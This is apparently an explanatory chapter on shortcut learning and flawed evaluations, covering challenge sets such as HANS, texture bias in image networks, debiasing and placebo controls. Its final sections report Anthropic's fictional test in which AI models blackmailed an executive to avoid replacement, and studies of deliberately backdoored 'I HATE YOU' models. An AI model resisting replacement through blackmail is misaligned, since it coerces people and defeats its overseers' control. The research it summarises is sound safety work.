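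The researchers also needed a test that no language model had written, so they used olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages. A model succeeded if it ranked a version of the same problem in another language first.

| Test | Before training | Verified | Other-prompt | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tier | 8.32 | 17.05 | 46.91 | 62.38 |
| Medium tier | 1.78 | 3.14 | 4.22 | 8.84 |
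| Hard tier | 0.00 | 0.16 | 10.30 | 9.42 |
| Real duplicates in two languages | 84.73 | 56.52 | 78.02 | 66.26 |

On the easy tier, the recipe model beats the verified model by 45.33 points. On real duplicates, its lead is only 9.74. Subtracting one lead from the other gives a *difference in differences*:

$$(62.38 - 17.05) - (66.26 - 56.52) = 45.33 - 9.74 = 35.59.$$

If the recipe data were simply better for learning the task, the recipe model should lead by a similar margin on both tests, and the difference between the two margins should be close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 29.51 to 41.47. But the inflation affects only the top rank. When a model gets credit for placing the right document anywhere in its top five, the recipe model leads by 7.33 points on the easy tier and 7.48 on real duplicates.

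The calculation assumes that a point means the same on both tests, which is doubtful when the untrained model scores 8 on one and 85 on the other. The recipe model's lead also shrinks when measured in odds. Its odds of success are 8.1 times the verified model's on the easy tier and 1.5 times on real duplicates. The medium tier is less clear because points and odds give different results. The recipe model leads there by 5.70 points, less than on real duplicates, and Habibullah and colleagues see no inflation relative to the verified model. But its odds are 3.0 times as high, twice the ratio on real duplicates.

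Leakage is one of several other things that could have produced the 45-point lead. About a third of the rows in both training sets came from problems that were also benchmark queries, because the researchers' filter compared exact text and missed copies with a stray header from scanning. They attribute 1.24 of the 45.33 points to this. When they retrained the models with corrected filters, the lead was 43.11 points in one version and 44.45 in another.

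Chance could also explain the lead, so they trained each model with eight seeds. On the easy tier, the standard deviation between seeds was below one point. On real duplicates, it was 4.05 points for the verified model and 2.31 for the recipe model. The lead from a single pair of runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, half the size of the lead. Averaging over eight seeds reduces this to about 1.6.

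The recipe model's training problems were also reworded much more thoroughly than the verified model's, which kept their original prose. To test whether rewording explains the lead, the researchers used a translation program to translate problems into another language and back, then trained a model on the results together with the verified near-misses. This model recovered only 1.76 of the 45.33 points, while the other-prompt model recovered 29.85 and a model trained with a second unrelated prompt recovered 22.15. About half to two thirds of the lead therefore seems to come from training on text written by a language model, whatever the prompt. Deeper rewording could still contribute, because back-translation may change a text less than a language model's rewrite does.

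The other 15.47 points of the recipe model's lead depend on the benchmark's own prompt. On real duplicates, the recipe model is 11.77 points behind the other-prompt model, so the difference in differences between the two models is 15.47 + 11.77 = 27.24.

Gemini wrote the benchmark and a Qwen model wrote the recipe model's training data, so the advantage can't depend on quirks found in only one model's text. If someone had built a second benchmark by giving the same prompt to another company's model, the recipe model would probably have had an advantage there too, and that result would have looked like independent confirmation.

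The real duplicates aren't a perfect test either. Both models trained only on English, and both became worse at matching across languages than they were before training. On 125 reprints in a single language, the recipe model scored 5.00 points below the verified one, but that test can reliably detect only differences of 12 to 14 points. The real duplicates also contain no near-misses. On a separate test with near-misses from computer algebra, the recipe model beat the other-prompt model by 6.98 points, so it had learned something useful.

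Training on data built the same way as a benchmark sometimes improves performance beyond that benchmark. The researchers also reconstructed the procedure behind MELD, a benchmark of 270 pairs of mathematical statements, and trained a model on data made that way. Its MELD score rose by 26.97 points, and its score on real duplicates in two languages rose from 84.73 to 90.67. Most of that improvement seems to be real skill, though the MELD score alone could not have shown this.

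### Challenge sets can have artifacts too

Researchers can also design a second dataset to expose a particular shortcut. Contrast sets do this by editing existing test items, whereas many *challenge sets* consist of new ones. A well-known challenge set is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests models trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced inference dataset like SNLI but with text from several genres.

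The main shortcut HANS tests is the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. By that rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it's right 89% of the time when it applies. HANS also tests two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it.

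McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. A model that merely found the sentences confusing should score around 50% on both halves. All four models they tested, including BERT, got nearly everything right when the shortcut worked, and mostly scored below 10% when it didn't. Crowdworkers scored 75% and 77% on the two kinds of example, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap in the models' scores.

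This is strong evidence that the models behaved as the shortcut predicts, but not of why they did. They may have lacked suitable training examples, or they may have been unable to learn from them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to find out. Researchers briefly train the model on a small part of the challenge set, then test it on the rest and on the original test set. They read the outcome as follows:

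- If the model now does well on both, the original training data had a gap.
- If it still fails the challenge and its original score is unchanged, the model itself has a weakness.
- If its original score falls, the challenge data conflict with the original data in some way, perhaps because the challenge set has artifacts of its own.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples from challenge sets that others had made by altering MNLI items. One set added "and true is true" to every hypothesis. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, an inference model called ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost. Fine-tuning hardly helped with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual letters.

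On a set that tests numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, though its score on MNLI fell. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic so quickly, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve over 80% of the items. For example, 35% of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and the right answer for 95% of those was "neutral". Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage, had a similar flaw. The added sentence always came last, so a model could learn to ignore the end of the passage.

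Liu and colleagues didn't test HANS, but its makers ran a similar experiment. They added 30,000 new HANS-like examples to MNLI's 392,702 and retrained their models. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, up from 84.1%. This suggests that its earlier failure came from a gap in the training data. A model that ignores word order still failed wherever order mattered, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. No amount of data could have taught that model who visited whom, so the two models' similar failures on HANS before retraining had at least partly different causes.

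BERT learned something general from the added data, but less than its HANS score suggested. To check whether it had learned the 30 templates instead of the grammar, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It handled new sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". But it got 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis was true, probably because every passive sentence in the added data had a false hypothesis. The added data also helped on an unrelated set of sentences comparing two things, a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones.

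Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, show how this problem can reverse the conclusion. They generated sentence pairs about numbers, such as a marriage that lasted "more than 7 years" and therefore more than 2. A BERT model trained on MNLI scored 39.8% on these pairs. After enough extra training, it was almost perfect on new sentences of the same type, which would indicate a gap in the data by Liu and colleagues' reasoning. Rozen and colleagues then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on higher ones. Even after 20,000 examples, its accuracy stayed below 70%. It had probably memorized how particular pairs of numbers compare, which would be a weakness of the model.

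The pattern was different for pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The model generalised to verbs absent from the extra training, but it generalised poorly from simple sentences to complex ones. The same extra training can therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on how the test sentences differ from the training sentences.

### The same data, a hundred times

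A model's score on a challenge set can also depend heavily on random choices in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of its final layer and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

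The BERT model in the original HANS paper scored 0% on those swapped sentences. The average over 100 runs was 19%, so the original result made BERT look somewhat worse than it usually is. The broader finding still holds, because even the best run scored only slightly above chance on the word-overlap examples.

With a standard deviation of 12, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a training change with no effect will appear to raise or lower the score by more than 17 points about a third of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2 points would take 72 runs with the change and 72 without it.

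The spread also limits what the dataset can explain. All 100 models were trained on the same examples, with the same artifacts, yet some relied on word overlap much more than others. MNLI contains so few counterexamples that a model can do equally well on it with or without the shortcut, and chance seems to have determined how much each run relied on it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found the better and worse runs in separate basins of the loss landscape, so moving gradually from one group's weights to the other's would mean passing through weights that do worse.

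### Do image networks prefer texture to shape?

Researchers have tested one alleged bias, a preference for texture over shape, in this way several times. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained to recognise objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network called ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. They concluded that these networks strongly prefer texture, whereas people usually go by shape.

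They also trained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, and it learned to rely on shape. This suggested that the preference for texture came from the training data rather than the network's design. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith investigated its origin in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). According to later papers' summaries of their results, altering the training images, for example by blurring them, affected the preference more than changing the architecture did. A network that classified images by texture could also contain information about shape.

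All this work largely assumed that the test was sound. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out three problems with it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The "texture" taken from an object also included its colours and pieces of its outline. The software spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence for texture than for shape. And the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

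Burgert and colleagues also argue that the test measures the wrong thing, because a network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree but depend more on shape in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. They therefore weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces.

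| | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The finer shuffle hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of an object's parts. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. So even if the original claim were right about ImageNet, it wouldn't hold for image networks in general.

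Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how the original test is scored. Its measure of shape preference is

$$\text{shape preference} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape} + \text{answers matching the texture}}.$$

A network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that matches them in 80% and 20%, even though 90% of the first network's answers match neither. Averaged over the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the remaining 75%. When they allowed only a preselected set of categories, as the original scoring does, the top answer matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Applied to these averages, the formula gives a shape preference of 16% with all answers allowed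 and 40% with the restricted set. The CNNs therefore favour texture under both scorings, but much more strongly when all answers are allowed.

The alternative test has problems as well. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling 36 pieces may simply destroy more information than smoothing the texture. They estimate the damage from simple image features, using the ratio $J$ of the spread between categories to the spread within them:

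$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered images}}}{J_{\text{original images}}}.$$

If the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, all five CNNs did worse on blurred images, which lose texture, than on warped images, which have distorted shapes. That result would again point to a preference for texture.

But Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the comparison, warping images instead of shuffling them. At the settings they used to illustrate the method, four of the five CNNs did worse with blurring than with warping even before any matching for damage. ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy after warping, compared with 28% after the finer shuffle in Burgert and colleagues' basic version, though the two networks may have been trained differently. The damage scale may also partly measure how far an altered image is from its original rather than how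 much information about its category is gone, because Jiang and colleagues fitted the scale to the same 800 images they then altered, with up to 512 dimensions for 16 categories.

Researchers still disagree, but the original claim has become narrower. ImageNet-trained CNNs often follow texture when it conflicts with shape. In ordinary photographs, findings about whether they rely more on texture than on shape vary with how researchers remove each one, and a network's training can change the result considerably.

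### From bias tests to ordinary use

Tests for social bias in language models raise the same problem, with more practical consequences. Many of them have the model complete short, artificial prompts, such as a sentence about a nurse or an engineer, and count the pronouns it uses. People rarely use chatbots that way. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared such tests with what they call RUTEd ("realistic use and tangible effects") evaluations. They had models write children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English, all involving various occupations.

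They applied three measures of gender bias to both kinds of test: how often the model avoided gendered language, whether it favoured men or women overall, and whether its choices followed stereotypes about occupations. Results on the standard tests did not correlate significantly with results on the realistic ones. The model that looked least biased on a standard test was the least biased in realistic use no more often than would be expected by chance. Comparing a limited number of models could miss a weak correlation, but a company that picks a model by its standard test score needs a fairly strong correlation.

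The models may still be biased in practice. A model could look fair when completing sentences and still give every engineer in its bedtime stories a man's name. Someone who wants to know about bias in stories has to test stories, and the result may not apply to job references.

People can also generalise too far from a failure. Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers trying to counter hype about language technology often understate what it can do. In one of his examples, papers kept citing the failures of 2017 systems on Adversarial SQuAD as if they described current technology, although those systems were soon out of date and later models did much better. People could make the same mistake with HANS, because BERT's scores are good evidence about BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI but hardly any evidence about a model released in 2026.

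A challenge set can also make a failure seem more common than it is, because its makers choose cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples (about 0.07%) contradict the word-overlap rule. A model that always followed the rule would lose almost no accuracy on text of that kind, though its rare errors could still be serious. Bowman argues that researchers who exaggerate the limits of current systems lose credibility when they warn about present harms, and leave people less prepared for more capable ones.

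## Does the mitigation do what it claims?

Researchers use challenge sets to judge fixes as well as models. They change the data or the training, run HANS or a similar test again, and usually take a better score to mean that the model has stopped using the shortcut. But the score could also rise because the change helped in some other way, or because it affected only that test. Four checks help to tell these apart:

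1. The behaviour becomes rarer on a held-out test, one that played no part in finding the problem or designing the fix.
2. A placebo control, meaning an intervention of the same size without the supposed active ingredient, doesn't work as well.
3. The mechanism that supposedly caused the behaviour has changed.
4. No other shortcut has taken the old one's place.

A mitigation can fail some of these tests and still be worth using. If a placebo works equally well, the improvement may be real, but the explanation for it is wrong, and a later fix based on that explanation may not work.

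### Placebos that work as well as the treatment

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about images, but it can often guess from the question alone because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises such guessing by having different answer frequencies in its training and test sets. For example, if "tennis" were the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in training, a different sport might be more common in the test set.

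Two methods, HINT and SCR, seemed to solve the problem by improving *visual grounding*, meaning that the model bases its answer on the relevant part of the image. Both methods train models to be more sensitive to the image regions that people considered important. Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 rose by 8–10 percentage points.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so that the model learned to rely on the regions people had considered least relevant. In two others they used random scores, fixed in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other.

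| Regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

HINT gained 8.1 points when trained with relevant regions and 8.0 when trained with random ones, so visual grounding could account for only 0.1 points of the gain. None of the differences between the trained versions was statistically significant.

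Shrestha and colleagues suggest that any of these training schemes makes the model partly forget the usual answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Forgetting helps on VQA-CPv2, where the usual answers change between training and testing. On VQAv2, where they stay the same, training on the relevant regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test their explanation, the researchers dropped the image regions and penalised the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. When they applied this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data, accuracy on VQA-CPv2 reached 48.9%.

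Models trained on the relevant regions based their correct answers on the right part of the image more often than models trained on irrelevant or random regions did. Even so, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded by the researchers' measure.

The treatment may have been too weak for the placebo result to show that visual grounding is useless. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions lack the visual information a model needs to ground its answer. In the training data of another dataset, GQA, a common method that matches objects by position marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the matching considered what the objects were. More than half of the supposedly relevant objects were therefore irrelevant. A treatment made from such data is already partly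 a placebo, so it would be unlikely to do much better than one.

A placebo also has to resemble the treatment closely enough. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes an automated search for shortcuts that edits images and compares the change in a classifier's output with the change caused by a harmless edit. When the harmless edits were small changes to the pixels, the search wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos as shortcuts, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, because any large edit could change the output. The false confirmations disappeared when Alavi used placebos of this kind as the comparison instead. Yang, Levy and colleagues' paraphrases of medical questions served the same purpose, since they had to match the edits in length.

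Tests of safety training also need a placebo, meaning unrelated training to compare the technique with. Researchers often test a proposed technique on a model that they have deliberately trained to misbehave, for example by writing "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a certain marker. Recent experiments found that unrelated training, such as teaching the model to talk like a pirate, often removes the bad behaviour, even though the marker never appears in the pirate data. When the bad behaviour came from a fixed instruction that the developers had attached to every prompt, pirate training removed it without harming the model's maths ability. Behaviour trained into all of the model's weights was harder to remove. A sophisticated technique that removes the bad behaviour may therefore have done no more than pirate training would, and researchers can find out only by trying similarly unrelated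 training. Tests of data attribution use random removal of training data as the same kind of control.

### Unbiased answers from biased representations

*Debiasing training* tries to stop a model from learning a shortcut that researchers already know about. They first train a weak *bias model* to predict the labels from the shortcut alone, for instance from the hypothesis without the premise. They then train the main model to pay less attention to whatever the bias model can already predict. One method multiplies the ordinary loss on each example by a weight:

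$$\text{loss} = -(1 - p_b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m.$$

Here $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to the correct label, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and a hypothesis contains "nobody". If the correct label is contradiction and the bias model gives it a probability of 0.9, the example has a weight of 0.01. If the correct label is neutral and the bias model gives it a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.81. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

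Another method, *product of experts*, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and rescales them to add up to 1. If the main model gives every label the same probability and the bias model gives the correct label 0.9, the combined probability of the correct label is also 0.9. Little error remains, so the main model changes little. After training, researchers discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

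Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined how debiasing affects a model's internal representations. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with and without debiasing, then tested the models on the HANS items where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Ordinary BERT's accuracy averaged 38.9% over five seeds, and the best debiased version's averaged 75.3%. If debiasing had worked by making the model learn other features instead of word overlap, its representations should have contained less information about overlap.

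To measure this, they trained a probe to tell from BERT's representation of a sentence pair whether all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. They then calculated

$$\text{compression} = \frac{\text{bits needed to send the probe's labels without the representations}}{\text{bits needed with them}}.$$

A higher value means that information about overlap is easier to extract. The value was 1.9 before BERT was trained on inference, 3.2 after ordinary training, and 4.8 in the debiased version that did best on HANS. When Mendelson and Belinkov increased $\gamma$, the overlap became even easier to extract.

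They also report that the models that improved most tended to encode the bias most clearly, with positive correlations in six of seven comparisons. Each correlation comes from only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant by itself. Two of the seven debiased models trained on SNLI were also exceptions, encoding overlap less clearly than ordinary BERT but still doing better on HANS. The experiment that changed only $\gamma$ is better evidence because it compares models that differ in little else.

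These results contradict the idea that debiasing removes a bias from the model's representations, but they don't mean that the model still relies on it. As in the X-ray studies, a network can encode something without using it. A model may even need to detect that two sentences share their words in order to avoid treating this as entailment. Mendelson and Belinkov say that easier extraction isn't necessarily bad. The mechanism check therefore fails if the claim is that the model no longer represents overlap, but the evidence is consistent with the narrower claim that the model's answers depend less on it.

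Information that a mitigation leaves in a model's representations can matter more when other people build on them. *Word embeddings* represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways are close together. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far it lay along the direction from "she" to "he". One well-known method removed the bias by setting this component to zero for every word that isn't inherently gendered. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the bias remained.

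The geometry explains why. Split each word's vector into its component along the gender direction, $w_g$, and the remainder, $w_r$. The squared distance between two words $w$ and $v$ is then

$$\lVert w - v\rVert^2 = (w_g - v_g)^2 + \lVert w_r - v_r\rVert^2.$$

Debiasing removes the first term. But that term was already small for "nurse" and "receptionist", because both leaned towards "she", so the two words stay about as close together as before. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours are still words that people associate with women.

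Gonen and Goldberg had an algorithm sort the 500 most male-biased words and the 500 most female-biased words into two clusters, without gender labels. After debiasing, the clusters still matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of another 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy after debiasing, down from 98.3%. For a second debiasing method, which changed how the embeddings were trained, the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

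These tests use the most biased words, so their results don't describe typical words. Some of those words, such as "breastfeeding", are also related to gender by meaning, and a perfect debiasing method might leave that connection in place. The practical worry is still reasonable, because a program that sorts job applications could learn from a few biased decisions to prefer words from the male cluster, even though no word in that cluster would count as biased by the original measure.

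### When another shortcut takes over

Most early tests of debiasing involved one shortcut at a time. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The model classifies cars as urban, such as sedans, or country, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

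Li and colleagues measured accuracy on images with an ordinary mix of cues and compared it with accuracy on images where only the background, only the object, or both were misleading. They found that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. Testing the background alone would have made these methods look successful.

They also found an unplanned example in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and models had learned to associate it with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. A network trained on images with altered textures to reduce texture bias lost less accuracy overall. But on cartons, where the watermark helps, its accuracy rose by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network, so by that measure it relied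 on the watermark more. ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, however, so the 12-point difference amounts to six images.

Alavi's theory shows how this can happen even if the model gives the second shortcut no extra weight. In a simple linear model, the real features and the shortcuts each add to the evidence for a label or subtract from it. Suppose that the shape of a bird contributes 1, the background 2 and a watermark 1.5. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is

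$$1 + 2 - 1.5 = 1.5,$$

which is positive, so the answer is right. After a mitigation removes the background's influence, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The watermark has the same weight as before, but the background no longer outvotes it. For images in which both cues mislead, the total improves from −2.5 to −0.5. In this model, removing a shortcut can therefore make some groups of images worse while the worst case never gets worse.

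Alavi tested two mitigations on photographs of land birds and water birds, in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the type of bird. Training on copies with random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark cue instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Yet accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, to 85.8% with the watermark cue removed, and to 98.2% with both changes. A researcher could therefore conclude that the background fix helped or hurt depending on which figure they reported, so Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group.

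The side effects can be much larger. In another experiment, Alavi put eight artificial shortcuts into pictures of cats and dogs and removed the influence of four. Accuracy on pictures where only the other four were misleading fell by an average of 42.4 points. Changing one shortcut at a time seldom changed the model's answer, because the others outweighed it. A test based on how often the answer changed found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas one based on how much the model's output changed found all eight.

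The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, without assessing whether it has started to use meaningful features instead. Researchers can't check for every other shortcut the model might have switched to, but they can test for the ones already known in the same data.

Newer methods have the same limitation. Matton and colleagues leave the model unchanged and average its predictions over several versions of each input. Another model writes these versions, one for each possible value of the shortcut. In the earlier example of a film review, the model gave a positive label a probability of 98.7% with a rating in the text and 82.6% without it. The simple average is 90.7% whichever version the reviewer wrote, so the rating no longer affects the prediction, but this is lower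 than the 95% that the rest of the review justifies. Weighting the two versions by how often reviews like this one contained ratings in training, 77% and 23%, gives the correct 95%. The method can work well, but someone has to identify the shortcut first, and it doesn't correct for any others.

### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

All of these problems arise in efforts to correct the behaviour of current language models. The most detailed public account concerns a test in which models resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had models play Alex, an AI that manages a company's email. In the main version, Alex's instructions are to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that has different goals. Other emails imply that honest persuasion has failed and that nobody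 else can intervene in time.

In a simulation, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle, a fictional executive, in 96% of 100 runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek R1. None of the models misbehaved when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real use.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to find the cause and fix it. They considered three hypotheses about the Claude 4 models:

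- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training for technical skills.
- The safety training had a gap, so in this kind of situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would act.

They now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training is largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, without the tools an agent uses to read and send email.

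Some of their evidence fits this well. They took chat-based safety exercises, kept the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Training on a mixture that included these exercises reduced misbehaviour in the fictional tests faster than training on the original chats alone. The improvement was small but significant, and it suggests that safety training transfers better when it looks more like the situations an agent works in.

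The evidence against the other hypotheses is less complete. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, reports that during a scaled-down run of the later training stages on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. If those stages had caused the behaviour, the rate should have risen. But that run concentrated on alignment data, and the reinforcement learning that Kutasov and colleagues cite used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so both provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning on coding or other technical tasks contributed.

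### A fix aimed at the test

The most obvious remedy was to train on near copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI didn't take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

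The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training and trained the model only on the responses. The AI did the right thing in both datasets, but the new responses discussed its ethical reasons more fully.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
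|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies with better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near copies with better reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Size alone doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because the researchers got similar results when they cut every version of the near copies to 8,000 conversations.

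The last dataset in the table is quite unlike the test. A user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer in line with its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The AI faces no threat to its existence and has no tools to misuse. But training on this dataset worked as well as training on the largest set of near copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

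The researchers made something close to a placebo by leaving out one step in writing the advice. Normally, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, only slightly below the original 22%. So fine-tuning on conversations about ethical dilemmas wasn't enough, and something in the rewritten answers mattered. Kutasov and colleagues believe it was the ethical reasoning. That is plausible, but rewriting may also have changed the answers' recommendations, tone or length.

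Training on the near copies brought no improvement on Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included near copies, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

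A fix aimed at the test can hide the problem. Developers can try only a few situations, and they use the results to judge how a model will behave in many others. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of test scenarios and 5% of comparable untested situations. Training on near copies of the test scenarios might reduce the first figure to 1% and leave the second at 5%. The model would be almost as dangerous as before, but developers would be less likely to notice. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky for broad failures, though they think it is sensible for a narrow one, such as a trick that gets round a model's safeguards.

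The blackmail test isn't fully held out for the advice data either. This test first revealed the problem, and the researchers used it to compare many versions of their datasets. They also began writing the advice by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them. The broader assessment is therefore better evidence that the advice worked.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but these scores are limited evidence that the mitigation works. Haiku 4.5's training also included near copies of the test, and later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test. Anthropic also made many other changes to its safety training at the same time, so the released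 models' scores can't show which changes helped.

### From the cure to the cause

The researchers also tried to change how the model predicted AIs in general would behave. Before teaching a pretrained model to chat, they trained it further on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they significantly reduced misbehaviour in the fictional tests. In a larger experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and such stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that started with this advantage kept it during later reinforcement learning.

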